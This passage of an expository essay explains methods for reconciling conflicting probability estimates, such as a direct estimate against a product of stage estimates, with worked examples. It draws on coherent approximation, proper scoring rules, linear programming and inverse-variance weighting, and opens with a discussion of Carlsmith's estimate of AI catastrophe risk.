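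Carlsmith answered that asking how likely we are to reach a nearly ideal future was too broad, because it would bring in the misuse of safe AI, mediocre outcomes without any obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it was important to ask how likely the world was to reach a state in which nobody would deploy systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could perhaps have stressed this more. Lifland accepted that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

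This proposal is closer to a separate estimate of the opposite, because it starts from what safety requires instead of reversing the stages of a disaster. But a safe end state by 2070 is not the opposite of a catastrophe by 2070, because it's possible that neither happens. A person could coherently give 30% to catastrophe and 25% to a safe end state, leaving 45% for futures in which nobody has built the systems or the danger remains unresolved. Those futures are too probable to ignore, since Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that the systems won't be feasible by 2070. Carlsmith's question about deployment also covers only some of the ways to avoid a catastrophe, because people might deploy a dangerous system and then stop it.

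In his review, Lifland used Carlsmith's six stages to reach an estimate of 30%, and gave 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. He did not estimate the probability of reaching a safe end state, so he had no second total to compare with the first. The list of things that must go right in Soares's 2022 post has the same limitation, because he doesn't give each requirement its own probability. He does allow for a route to survival outside his list, in which people copy human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI.

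A full check would need estimates for both the event and its opposite, using the same definition and deadline and allowing for other routes to each outcome. It would also help to have different people make the two estimates without seeing each other's chains. These people would have to be assigned at random, because if optimists estimated the catastrophe and pessimists estimated its opposite, the sum could be low simply because the two groups disagree about the future.

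## Adjusting all judgments to the nearest coherent set

An event and its opposite are the simplest case. When a person has given probabilities to many related events, correcting one probability can create a conflict with another. Coherent approximation avoids this by moving all the probabilities at once to the coherent set that is closest overall.

*Coherent probability from incoherent judgment* (Osherson, Lane and colleagues, 2001) tested this method on college students who had estimated the chances of simple and complex weather events. None of the students gave coherent estimates, but the method found coherent sets close to their answers. *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (Osherson and Vardi, 2006) extended it to a panel of experts who judge different but overlapping events. The method also applies to a person with one direct estimate and several stage estimates, who can be treated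 as a panel with one member.

The method has four steps:

1. List every event that the person judged, with its probability.
2. List the possible outcomes. For each outcome, write 1 for every event that happens and 0 for every event that doesn't. The coherent sets are the mixtures of these rows, meaning their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The weights are the probabilities of the outcomes.
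3. Choose a measure of distance between two sets of numbers. Osherson and Vardi use the sum of the squared differences.
4. Find the mixture with the smallest distance from the original judgments.

Suppose a person gives 0.2 to an event A and 0.3 to "A and B", which breaks the conjunction rule. There are three outcomes to consider:

| Outcome | A | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A does not happen | 0 | 0 |
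| A happens without B | 1 | 0 |
| Both happen | 1 | 1 |

A mixture of these rows can give A any probability from 0 to 1, and "A and B" any probability up to that of A. The nearest such pair to 0.2 and 0.3 is 0.25 and 0.25, with a total squared change of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Changing only one of the two numbers would double the total to 0.1² = 0.01.

### Panels and missing answers

The usual way to combine several experts' estimates is to average them. The averages are coherent if every expert is coherent and answers every question, but may not be if some experts skip questions. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, gives an example. Alice gives 0.75 to event P and 0.20 to event Q. Bob gives 0.60 to P and 0.40 to "P and Q". Chris gives 0 to both Q and "P and Q". Each of them is coherent, but the averages are 0.10 for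 Q and 0.20 for "P and Q", which cannot be more probable than Q. Coherent approximation keeps the average of 0.675 for P and gives 0.15 to both Q and "P and Q". Predd and colleagues developed this use of the method further in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), so that experts need to judge only the events they feel comfortable judging.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a flaw in this treatment of missing answers in a blog post, *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017). Suppose that exactly one of three possibilities is true. Amira gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, while Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6 to the first two and skips the third. Benito's answers commit him to 0.2 for the third, so it shouldn't matter whether he states it. But the nearest coherent set is 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15 if he does, and 0.2625, 0.6125 and 0.125 if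 he doesn't. Giving each expert the same total weight doesn't remove the difference. Pettigrew suggests replacing an incomplete set of answers with all the coherent ways of completing it, and measuring distance to that range.

Restating an opinion can also change the result when all the judgments come from one person. Suppose the person who gave 0.2 to A and 0.3 to "A and B" adds that A has a 0.8 chance of not happening. This repeats the first judgment, but it moves the nearest coherent probability from 0.25 to 0.233 because the opinion about A now counts twice. Anyone using the method should therefore settle the list of judgments, without restatements, before calculating anything.

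### The computing problem

Large panels make the calculation difficult. In one of the data sets that Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues used, 47 business students made 1,598 stock forecasts built from 30 basic events. Because each event can either happen or not, there are more than a billion possible outcomes, and a direct calculation needs a weight for each one. The general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast on every case as the problems grow. Osherson and Vardi's program, a random search that worked on an approximate list of outcomes, needed several hours for this panel.

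Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues reduced this to about ten seconds by enforcing coherence in small groups. Each group contains a compound event and its parts, such as P, Q and "P and Q". Their algorithm moves the first group to its nearest coherent values, adjusts the next group using the updated numbers, and cycles through all the groups until the numbers settle, which took no more than ten cycles in their data.

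The result is approximate because every group of judgments can be coherent even when the whole set is not. Suppose events P, Q and R each have probability 0.5, and each pair has probability 0 of happening together. The judgments about any two events are coherent, since the events could be the two sides of a coin. But the judgments about all three are incoherent, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't total more than 1, and these total 1.5. The algorithm may also return a coherent set that is not quite the nearest.

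None of this matters for a single chain with a handful of stages, which an ordinary spreadsheet can handle.

### A better total score in every outcome

A stronger argument for the method than tidiness comes from the Brier score, which forecasters often use to measure accuracy. The score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people minimise their expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.6 and says so expects a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, but saying 0.65 raises this to 0.2425. The absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule, because saying 0.65 would lower the expected score from 0.48 to 0.47.

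Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. They also proved that no other set can match or beat a coherent set in every outcome. Both results hold for any proper scoring rule that changes without jumps. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had begun this line of work with squared penalties.

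The example of A and B confirms the first half:

| Outcome | Total for 0.2 and 0.3 | Total for 0.25 and 0.25 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does not happen | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| A happens without B | 0.730 | 0.625 | 0.105 |
| Both happen | 1.130 | 1.125 | 0.005 |

The proof is geometric. The person's probabilities form a point with one coordinate for each event. Each possible outcome is also a point, and the total Brier score is the squared distance from the person's point to the outcome that occurs. The coherent sets fill the region between the outcomes, which in this example is a triangle with the three outcomes at its corners. This region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Moving from a point outside a convex region to the nearest point in it reduces the distance to every point of the region, including every corner. The squared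 distance to each corner falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which here is 0.005. The same argument works for other proper scoring rules, each with its own measure of distance.

The guarantee covers only the total score. If both events happen, the score for "A and B" worsens from 0.49 to 0.5625, while the score for A improves from 0.64 to 0.5625. No adjustment can avoid this risk, because lowering a probability worsens its score if the event happens, and raising it worsens its score if the event doesn't. So someone who cares only about the final event in a chain has no guarantee that the adjustment will improve its score. The guaranteed gain in the total is also small when the conflict is small. A later section covers experiments on whether the method improves accuracy by a useful amount.

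Philosophers have used the theorem to argue that a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) summarises the argument that incoherent beliefs are objectionable because some coherent alternative is more accurate no matter how the world turns out. The original proof mostly assumes that the total penalty is the sum of separate penalties for each event, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) reports that later proofs need much weaker conditions.

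### Why stage estimates are harder

The theorem covers probabilities of events, such as the rain forecaster's 0.4 for a wet day 1 and 0.2 for two wet days. It does not cover the forecaster's 0.8 for day 2, which is conditional, as most stage estimates are. If day 1 is dry, there is no 0 or 1 to compare the 0.8 with. The coherent sets also don't form a convex region, because the chain rule requires the direct estimate to be the product of the other two numbers. Averaging the answers of two coherent forecasters can therefore produce an incoherent set. For example, (0.2, 0.2, 0.04) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.64) are both coherent, but their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.34), and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

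Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, explains that when the coherent region is not convex, a computer may stop at a set that is closer to the original judgments than its neighbours are, but not the closest of all. Rewriting the problem in terms of outcome probabilities makes the region convex, but each conditional probability then becomes a ratio, so the distance to minimise may have several low points.

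With three numbers, it is still easy to search every possibility. Write a for the revised probability of rain on day 1 and b for the revised conditional probability. The task is to minimise

(a − 0.4)² + (b − 0.8)² + (ab − 0.2)²

The nearest coherent set is about 0.35 for rain on day 1, 0.78 for rain on day 2 given rain on day 1, and 0.27 for both. The total squared change is 0.008, compared with 0.014 for changing only the direct estimate, 0.023 for changing only the day 1 probability, and 0.09 for changing only the conditional probability. The conditional probability changes least because it has the least effect on the product. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.81 raises the product by 0.004, while raising the day 1 probability from 0.4 to 0.41 raises the product by 0.008.

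Incoherent conditional judgments still expose a person to a certain loss. Nau follows de Finetti in treating a probability as a price at which the person will buy or sell a bet, with a refund if the condition fails. Suppose the forecaster trades tickets that pay 1 if they win, at these prices:

- 0.40 for rain on day 1
- 0.20 for rain on both days
- 0.80 for rain on day 2, with the price refunded if day 1 is dry

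A bettor buys one ticket on both days being wet for 0.20, then sells the forecaster one refundable ticket for 0.80 and 0.8 of a day-1 ticket for 0.32. This leaves the bettor with 0.92. If day 1 is dry, the bettor refunds 0.80. If only day 1 is wet, the bettor pays 0.80 on the day-1 ticket. If both days are wet, the bettor pays that 0.80 plus 1 on the refundable ticket, but wins 1 on the ticket for both days. The profit is 0.12 in every case, which is the gap between the product, 0.32, and the direct estimate, 0.20.

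Nau scores a conditional judgment in the same spirit, counting its penalty only if the condition occurs. Under this rule, the nearest set by squared distance does not always beat the original numbers:

| Outcome | Original: 0.4, 0.8, 0.2 | Nearest by squared distance: 0.35, 0.78, 0.27 | Alternative: 0.353, 0.739, 0.261 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 is dry | 0.200 | 0.192 | 0.193 |
| Only day 1 is wet | 1.040 | 1.102 | 1.033 |
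| Both days are wet | 1.040 | 1.012 | 1.033 |

If only day 1 is wet, the adjusted forecaster does worse than before. But a form of the guarantee still holds, because Nau proved that whenever conditional judgments are incoherent, some other set of numbers scores better in every outcome. The last column shows a coherent set that does so for the rain example. It is the nearest coherent set when the squared change in the conditional probability is multiplied by a, the revised probability that day 1 is wet. This weighting makes sense because the conditional judgment faces a penalty only if day 1 is wet. It also makes the search easier because the weighted distance, unlike the unweighted one, is convex in the outcome probabilities.

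A simpler way to avoid conditional judgments is to multiply the stage estimates first. The forecaster then has two estimates of the same event, 0.32 and 0.20, and the nearest single value is their average, 0.26. The original theorem applies to this pair, so their total penalty falls whether or not both days are wet. But the 0.4 for day 1 stays fixed, so the conditional probability must fall to 0.65.

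### How the measure of distance affects the answer

The choice of distance makes little difference in the rain example, where measuring changes in log-odds instead gives 0.26 for two wet days, but it matters more in longer chains. The earlier chain has stages of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 and a product of 5%. If the direct estimate is 20% and the event can't happen by any other route, minimising squared changes in probability gives the event only 6%. Minimising squared changes in log-odds gives 11%, and averaging the product with the direct estimate gives 12.5%.

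When the stage probabilities are small, changing one of them by a few points barely moves the product, so the smallest adjustment that makes the estimates coherent is to cut the direct estimate. The 6% therefore doesn't reflect any evidence that the stage estimates are better. Someone who uses this method without noticing the effect has largely decided in favour of the product before looking at the reasons for either number.

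Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares squared distance with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory that depends on the ratios between probabilities. In the generalised form he uses, the divergence of one set of numbers, c, from another, d, is the sum over all the possibilities of

c × ln(c/d) − c + d

His example concerns two imaginary experts, again Amira and Benito, who estimate the chance that the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019:

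| Expert | Stated chances of "yes" and "no" | Nearest by squared distance | Nearest by Kullback-Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.83 and 0.17 |
| Benito | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

Minimizing squared distance adds the same amount to each number, while minimizing Kullback-Leibler divergence multiplies each by the same factor. These are the equal additions and proportional scaling from the previous section. Squared distance gives the less extreme answer when the stated numbers add up to less than 1, as they do here, and Kullback-Leibler divergence does when they add up to more than 1.

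Pettigrew then asks whether it matters if we make each expert's probabilities coherent before or after averaging. The order makes no difference if we use squared distance with ordinary averages, or Kullback-Leibler divergence with geometric averages. Geometric averaging raises each expert's number to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies these together, and then rescales the products to add up to 1. For coherent probabilities of an event and its opposite, this is the same as averaging the log-odds.

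Other combinations can give conflicting answers. Suppose Amira's weight is 0.4 and Benito's is 0.6. With squared distance and ordinary averages, the chance of a pandemic in 2019 is 0.46 in either order. With Kullback-Leibler divergence and ordinary averages, it is 0.48 if we repair the experts' judgments first and 0.44 if we average first. Pettigrew proves that, within a broad family of distances, only squared distance always gives the same answer in either order with ordinary averages, and only Kullback-Leibler divergence does so with geometric averages.

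A third option is to find, in one step, the coherent set with the smallest average distance from the experts' judgments. With either matched pair, this gives the same answer as the two-step methods. For Kullback-Leibler divergence, the match depends on measuring from the coherent set to the experts' judgments, because the distance is different in the other direction.

These results don't show which distance is correct. Pettigrew says they become useful when there is an independent argument for a distance or for a way of averaging, because choosing one then determines the other. He also proves them for possibilities that exclude one another and cover every case, and stage estimates don't fit that description. If two forecasters are made coherent and their stage and direct estimates are then averaged, the result can be incoherent again, as the example of (0.5, 0.5, 0.34) showed. For chains,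 averaging the forecasters' outcome probabilities and working out the stages from those is safer.

### Linear programming and ranges

Nau offers an alternative that avoids the awkward ratios. Linear programming is a standard technique for finding the best value of a quantity when the quantity and all the limits on it involve only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. Nau takes the outcome probabilities as the unknowns. The judgment that day 2 has a 0.8 chance of rain after a wet day 1 then becomes a simple equation:

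P(both days wet) = 0.8 × P(day 1 wet)

If the judgments are incoherent, no set of outcome probabilities satisfies all the equations, so the program finds the smallest error v that lets every equation hold to within v. For the rain example, v is about 0.043, and the adjusted numbers are 0.36 for day 1, 0.68 for the conditional probability and 0.24 for both days. The conditional probability moves much further than under squared distance, because the program weights its error by the chance that day 1 is wet. The adjusted numbers don't always score better either. If both days are wet, their total penalty is 1.09, compared with 1.04 for the original numbers.

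Nau tested the approach on the causes of death from Lindley and colleagues' paper. Besides the four probabilities that added up to 0.95, the expert had judged that a natural death would come from heart failure with probability 0.41, cancer with 0.31 and other diseases with 0.28. Treating all seven judgments as equally reliable, the program raised each of the original four by 0.012 or 0.013, so that they added up to 1. It also lowered the 0.41 to 0.395, raised the 0.31 to 0.325 and left the 0.28 unchanged.

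People can also give ranges instead of single numbers. Nau interprets the bottom of a range as the price at which the person would buy a bet, and the top as the price at which they would sell it. The ranges are coherent if at least one set of outcome probabilities fits them all. Linear programming can then find the lowest and highest coherent value for each judgment. Suppose the forecaster gives these ranges:

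| Judgment | Stated range | Range after applying the laws of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on day 1 | 0.35–0.45 | 0.35–0.40 |
| Rain on day 2, given rain on day 1 | 0.70–0.90 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Rain on both days | 0.12–0.28 | 0.245–0.28 |

The chance of two wet days must be at least 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245, which rules out most of the direct estimate's range. The direct estimate's upper limit of 0.28 then rules out the higher values for the two stages.

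Ranges show how much the judgments leave open, but a narrow result doesn't always mean the information is good. If the forecaster had put the upper limit for both days at 0.25 instead of 0.28, the result would be 0.245–0.25, which looks almost exact but is narrow only because the stated ranges barely overlap. That is a reason to doubt the stated ranges. With an upper limit of 0.24, they would not overlap at all.

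### Is the nearest set the best supported?

One objection is that being close to a set of mistaken numbers is not evidence that the adjusted numbers are right. In the example of A and B, the adjustment gives both A and "A and B" a probability of 0.25, which implies that B is certain if A happens. The person never said this and probably doesn't believe it. The adjustment produces it only because the nearest coherent pair lies on the edge of the coherent region.

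The dominance theorem doesn't answer this objection. It shows that giving both judgments 0.25 beats the original 0.2 and 0.3 in every outcome, but no coherent set beats every other coherent set in all outcomes. Suppose the person has good records showing that A and B happen together 30% of the time, but gave 0.2 for A carelessly. A revision to 0.5 for A and 0.3 for "A and B" might be much better supported. Its total penalty would be 0.34 if A happens without B and 0.74 if both happen, compared with 0.625 and 1.125 for the nearest set. It would do worse only if A didn't happen, with a penalty of 0.34 instead of 0.125.

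The best defence of the method is that it can find the coherent probabilities that make the stated numbers most likely. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues point out that minimizing squared distance does this if the stated numbers are coherent probabilities plus independent, normally distributed random errors with equal variance. These assumptions are reasonable for someone who has considered each judgment equally carefully and has no idea which one is wrong, but not for someone who has records for one judgment and a guess for another, or who left out some routes to the event.

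Even under those assumptions, the single most likely set can be misleading. Averaging over all the coherent sets, with more weight on those that better explain the stated numbers, would leave some chance of A without B.

Nau says that reconciling incoherent judgments should involve introspection and careful reassessment, not automatic acceptance of a program's solution. He suggests using the calculation to explore coherent alternatives near the original numbers, changing the weights until the person is satisfied. This seems the right way to use it. The nearest set is a reasonable starting point when no judgment is known to be more reliable than another, and a person who knows that some are more reliable can give them more weight so that they change less.

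## Weighting the two estimates by the size of their errors

Anyone who wants to adjust the more reliable judgments less has to say how reliable each one is. Lindley and colleagues do this by treating each stated number as an imperfect reading of one of the person's underlying coherent probabilities. For example, the rain forecaster's 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 might be readings of 0.36, 0.75 and 0.27. Reconciliation means estimating the underlying numbers from the stated ones. They call this the internal approach because people investigate their own opinions. An outsider deciding what to believe would also have to judge the person's skill, which is a separate problem.

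The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of data, with the stated numbers as the data. The person also needs to know the size of the errors and to have a prior, which describes what the underlying numbers were likely to be before anyone stated them. Lindley and colleagues usually make the prior flat, so that it favours no value. The choice of prior matters little if the errors are small. In one of their examples, the errors have half the spread of the underlying log-odds for a given outcome, and a more informative prior changes a stated 0.67 only to 0.66 and a stated 0.82 only to 0.80.

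### From error sizes to weights

Suppose that a direct estimate d and a product estimate P refer to the same event. Their errors are independent, average out to zero, and have variances V(d) and V(P). A pooled figure that gives weight w to the product and 1 − w to the direct estimate has variance

(1 − w)² × V(d) + w² × V(P)

This is smallest when

w = V(d) / [V(d) + V(P)]

Each estimate's weight is then proportional to its precision, and the pooled figure's precision is the sum of the two. If the product has half the variance of the direct estimate, it gets two-thirds of the weight. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, traces this weighting method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on pairs of forecasts.

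Least squares, which minimises the sum of squared changes to the stated numbers, gives the same weights. If the errors are independent, normal and equally variable, the coherent set that best explains the stated numbers is the one nearest to them by squared distance. When the variances differ, least squares divides each squared change by the variance of that number's error. For a chain, the result only approximately matches inverse-variance weighting, because the chain rule multiplies the unknowns together.

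### An event with a necessary earlier stage

Lindley and colleagues apply this to an event that cannot happen without an earlier one. Their example is death from cancer, which requires that the person first develop cancer. Write a for the probability of the earlier stage and b for the probability of the event given that stage. If the two estimates have errors e and f, their product is

(a + e)(b + f) = ab + be + af + ef

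The last term is small when both errors are small. If e and f are independent and each has variance V, the product's variance is about (a² + b²)V. The direct estimate also has variance V, so inverse-variance weighting gives

reconciled value = d + (ab − d) / (1 + a² + b²)

The precision of the weighted average is 1 + 1/(a² + b²) times that of a single stated number. In the cancer example, the person estimates a 0.40 probability of developing cancer, a 0.70 probability of dying from it if they develop it, and, when asked directly, a 0.35 probability of dying from cancer.

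| Example | Direct estimate | Stages | Product | a² + b² | Reconciled value | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from cancer | 0.35 | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 2.54 times |
| Rain on both days | 0.20 | 0.40, 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 2.25 times |

The reconciled value is closer to the product in both cases, because multiplying by a number below 1 shrinks the error in the other number. When a² + b² exceeds 1, the product gets less weight than the direct estimate. With two stages of 0.9, for example, the sum is 1.62 and the product gets only 38% of the weight. The gains in precision are also smaller than they sound, since multiplying precision by 2.25 reduces the standard deviation by only a third.

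The same idea works with more than two estimates. If neither of two events has to come first, the chain rule can start with either one, which gives two products to combine with the direct estimate. Lindley and colleagues do this for a pair of election contests. Their combined estimate for one pair of results is 0.129, up from the stated 0.1, and its precision is 7.9 times that of the original. The 7.9 figure assumes that the three estimates have independent errors, which is hard to believe when one observer makes them all about the same two contests.

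### Chains with more stages

In a longer chain, a small error in one stage changes the product by that error multiplied by all the other stages, which is the error times P/stage. If every stated number has the same variance, the product's variance is R times as large, where

R = sum of (P / stage)²

The reconciled value is d + (P − d)/(1 + R), and its precision is 1 + 1/R times that of a stated number.

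A second version assumes that the errors have equal variance in log-odds. A small error e in the log-odds of a stage changes the stage itself by about stage × (1 − stage) × e, and the product by P × (1 − stage) × e. Dividing by P × (1 − P) turns this into a change in the product's log-odds, so

R = sum of [(1 − stage) / (1 − P)]²

The pooling formula is the same, except that it now applies to the log-odds of d and P.

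The two versions nearly agree for the rain example. R is 0.80 in probabilities and 0.87 in log-odds, and the reconciled values are 0.27 and 0.26. They separate as the chain grows. The table gives the weight on the product when every stage has a probability of 0.6:

| Number of stages | Product | Weight on product, equal errors in probability | Weight on product, equal errors in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
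| 2 | 36% | 58% | 56% |
| 3 | 22% | 72% | 56% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 96% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 99.9% | 38% |

Suppose the direct estimate and each number in the ten-stage chain have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Multiplication shrinks the stage errors, so the product has a standard deviation of only 0.16 points, and the formula gives almost no weight to the direct estimate. But a 5-point standard deviation makes no sense for an event with a probability near 0.6%, because the estimate would often have to be negative. In the log-odds version, the direct estimate has the same proportional error however rare the event is, and each added stage adds a new error to the product.

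The difference reverses when the stages are nearly certain. Ten stages of 0.95 multiply to 60%, and the product gets 20% of the weight in the probability version but 87% in the log-odds version. This happens because an error of 5 points is large for a stage of 0.95, while an ordinary error in the stage's log-odds barely changes its probability.

For the earlier three-stage chain, with stages of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 and a direct estimate of 20%, the probability formula gives 6% and the log-odds formula gives 11%. Searching all the coherent sets gives the same results. Lindley and colleagues suspect that the probability version doesn't suit small probabilities and suggest using log-odds instead. The probability version's behaviour in long chains supports their suspicion.

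However, *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that one unreliable source can move an average of log-odds by any amount, because the scale has no ends. The average of 20% and one in a million is about 10% using probabilities but only 0.05% using log-odds. The post also argues that decisions depend on probabilities, so the difference between 0.01% and 0.0000001% rarely matters as much as its size in log-odds suggests. Someone who uses log-odds should therefore assign a larger variance to any extreme estimate that has little evidence behind it.

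Both versions also assume that the event cannot happen by other routes. If it has the earlier 2% chance of happening when the three-stage chain fails, the indirect total is 6.9%. The 2% is also a judgment with its own error, and because the chain usually fails, nearly all of that error carries into the total. With equal errors in probability, the weight on the indirect total falls from 94% to 51%, and the reconciled value rises from 6% to 13%. With equal errors in log-odds, the reconciled value stays at 11%. Much of the weight that the probability version gave the product therefore came from treating the chance of other routes as exactly zero.

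### Errors that move together

People who judge an event and its stages in one sitting often have the same facts in mind for all of them, so the errors are likely to share a direction. The weight on the product then becomes

w = [V(d) − C] / [V(d) + V(P) − 2C]

where C is the covariance of the two errors, meaning their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. If the two variances are equal, the weight is one half whatever the correlation.

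Lindley and colleagues show the effect with the probability of a major energy crisis in the United States within a decade. The person says 0.7 directly. The person also says 0.5 if effective new methods of using solar energy appear and 0.8 if they don't, and the chance that they appear is known to be 0.5. The last three numbers imply 0.65 for a crisis. This is not a chain of necessary stages, since a crisis can happen either way, but the pooling works in the same manner:

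| Assumption about the errors | Reconciled value | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with the chance of new solar methods known | 0.67 | 3 times |
| Independent, with that chance also a judgment | 0.67 | 2.7 times |
| Correlations of 0.5, with that chance known | 0.67 | 1.5 times |

A correlation of 0.5 takes away three-quarters of the gain in precision and limits how much a finer analysis can add. If the errors are independent, splitting the future into n equally likely conditions and judging the event under each makes the reconciled value n + 1 times as precise as a single judgment. But if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the reconciled value is always less than twice as precise, however many conditions the person considers.

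In the rain example, too, correlations of 0.5 among the three errors move the reconciled value only from 0.27 to 0.25, but they reduce its precision from 2.25 times the original to 1.2 times. Lindley and colleagues think correlations tend to have little effect on the reconciled probability but a large effect on its precision.

That is reassuring when the estimates are close together. In the energy example, any average of 0.65 and 0.70 would have been within a few points of 0.67. It fails for the three-stage chain, where the estimates are 5% and 20%. The next table uses equal errors in log-odds and the same correlation between every pair of judgments:

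| Correlation | Weight on product | Reconciled value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.6 | −12% | 23% |

Correlated errors in the stages add up instead of partly cancelling, so a generally optimistic or pessimistic mood makes the product of the stage estimates much less reliable. With a correlation of 0.6, the product's weight is negative, and the reconciled value is higher than both estimates.

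A negative weight can make sense when the two estimates share a mistake. Suppose the mistake lowers the first estimate by 1 point and the second by 2. The truth is then as far above the first estimate as the first is above the second, so doubling the first and subtracting the second recovers it exactly. In general, the less reliable estimate gets a negative weight when the correlation between the errors exceeds the smaller of their standard deviations divided by the larger.

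But the calculation is then very sensitive to the correlation. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) explains that the calculated uncertainty is greatest at this threshold. Beyond it, a higher assumed correlation makes the result look more precise. Assuming a perfect correlation is therefore not always the cautious choice, and anyone who accepts a negative weight needs to know the correlation accurately.

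Forecasters with long records can estimate the shared error, but they also have difficulty weighting for it. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) notes that weights based only on the size of each error ignore shared error, while weights that can go negative may cancel it but can be unstable. According to *Too similar to combine?*, forecasters usually ignore or trim negative weights. Trimming helps when the estimated weights vary widely, but a cutoff of zero is arbitrary. With a cutoff chosen to improve performance, the paper reports gains over equal weights of more than 10% for inflation forecasts and more than 20% for unemployment forecasts in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Even so, *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) says supposedly optimal weights perform poorly on new data unless the forecaster corrects them.

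A person judging one unprecedented event has no such record, so choosing a correlation of 0.6 instead of 0.5 is only a guess. It seems best to keep the weight between 0 and 1. The simplest alternative is an equal average, which, as Clemen and Winkler (1986) observe, requires no information about precision or dependence. It treats the estimates as interchangeable. Someone with no view about which estimate is better has little reason to do anything else, but must still choose whether to average probabilities or log-odds.

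### Where the error sizes come from

Lindley and colleagues estimate the variances by asking the person for a range around each probability and treating its width as a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. In their trial, a subject estimated the probabilities that he would eventually die of cancer, heart disease, stroke, other natural causes or unnatural causes, and they added up to only 0.83. If the variances are assumed equal, each probability rises by 0.034. Using variances taken from the ranges raises each probability in proportion to its variance, so most of the missing 0.17 goes to those with the widest ranges.

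The rain forecaster's earlier ranges show how this works for a chain. Half their widths are 0.05 for day 1, 0.10 for day 2 after a wet day 1, and 0.08 for both days. Taking these as the standard deviations for the moment, the product's variance is

(0.8 × 0.05)² + (0.4 × 0.10)² = 0.0032

The direct estimate's variance is 0.08² = 0.0064, twice the product's, so the product gets two-thirds of the weight and the reconciled value is 0.28. The stage estimates are then adjusted to about 0.375 and 0.75 to match it. The second changes more because its range is wider, even though a change in the first has more effect on the product.

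The multiple doesn't affect these weights, but it does affect the precision. If half the width is one standard deviation, the reconciled 0.28 has a standard deviation of 0.046; if it is two, the standard deviation is 0.023. People differ in what they mean by a range, and Brown and Lindley warn that someone unused to the task may give bounds that are much too narrow, while a well-informed person who lacks confidence may give bounds that are too wide. They think training can correct some of these errors. If a person is equally overconfident about every number, the weights don't change, but if the person is overconfident only about the stages, perhaps because a detailed story feels more certain, the product gets too much weight.

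Brown and Lindley also consider a different measure of reliability, how far a number might move if the person thought about it for longer without learning anything new. The probability of heads on a coin toss would stay at 0.5, but a probability of 0.5 that one crew wins a boat race might not. People seem to settle conflicts informally in a similar way, by changing the numbers they hold least firmly. The measure is unclear unless someone specifies how much more thought is meant, and what kind. A stubborn person's numbers may also be stable but inaccurate.

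Correlations are harder to obtain. Lindley and colleagues suggest asking for the range of one number while holding another fixed, then comparing it with the original range. If the range shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12, the correlation has a magnitude of 0.8, because the ratio of the widths is √(1 − correlation²). They concede that this may demand too much of people, and propose asking only for upper and lower limits on each correlation, which would give a range for the precision.

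The gap between the estimates provides a check on all these figures. Brown and Lindley illustrate this with the demand for lighting energy. One method gives 2 billion kilowatt-hours, with a 95% range of 20% either way, and the other gives 4 billion, with a range of 40% either way. The two ranges barely touch. Inverse-variance weighting nevertheless gives 2.1 billion with a range of about 1.7 to 2.5, which is slightly narrower than either range alone. Brown and Lindley criticise this weighting because the pooled precision takes no account of how far apart the estimates are.

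If the stated errors were right, a gap this wide would occur less than 2% of the time, so the ranges are probably too narrow or one method is biased. A simple precaution is to enlarge both errors by the same factor until the gap is no longer surprising. This leaves the pooled estimate at 2.1 billion but widens its range to about 1.2 to 3.1 billion. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions* offers a more principled method, which replaces the normal distribution with t-distributions. These give more probability to very large errors, so a wide gap can count as evidence that one of the estimates is badly wrong.

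### Whether the observer has to be coherent too

The variances and correlations are also judgments, and they can conflict. Lindley and colleagues describe the person as two characters, a fallible subject who states the probabilities and a coherent investigator who knows how the subject tends to err. They ask why the investigator should be coherent when the subject isn't, and why there would be any inconsistency if the subject could consult a coherent investigator. A second investigator could reconcile the first one's judgments, but would need a third, and so on without end.

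They answer that the regress has to stop somewhere, and that the assumption is less strange than it sounds. A person reflecting with pencil and paper can often find and repair their own earlier inconsistencies. They also point out that one set of judgments about errors can serve for many problems, but admit that a reader might well find a naive reconciliation easier for a single problem.

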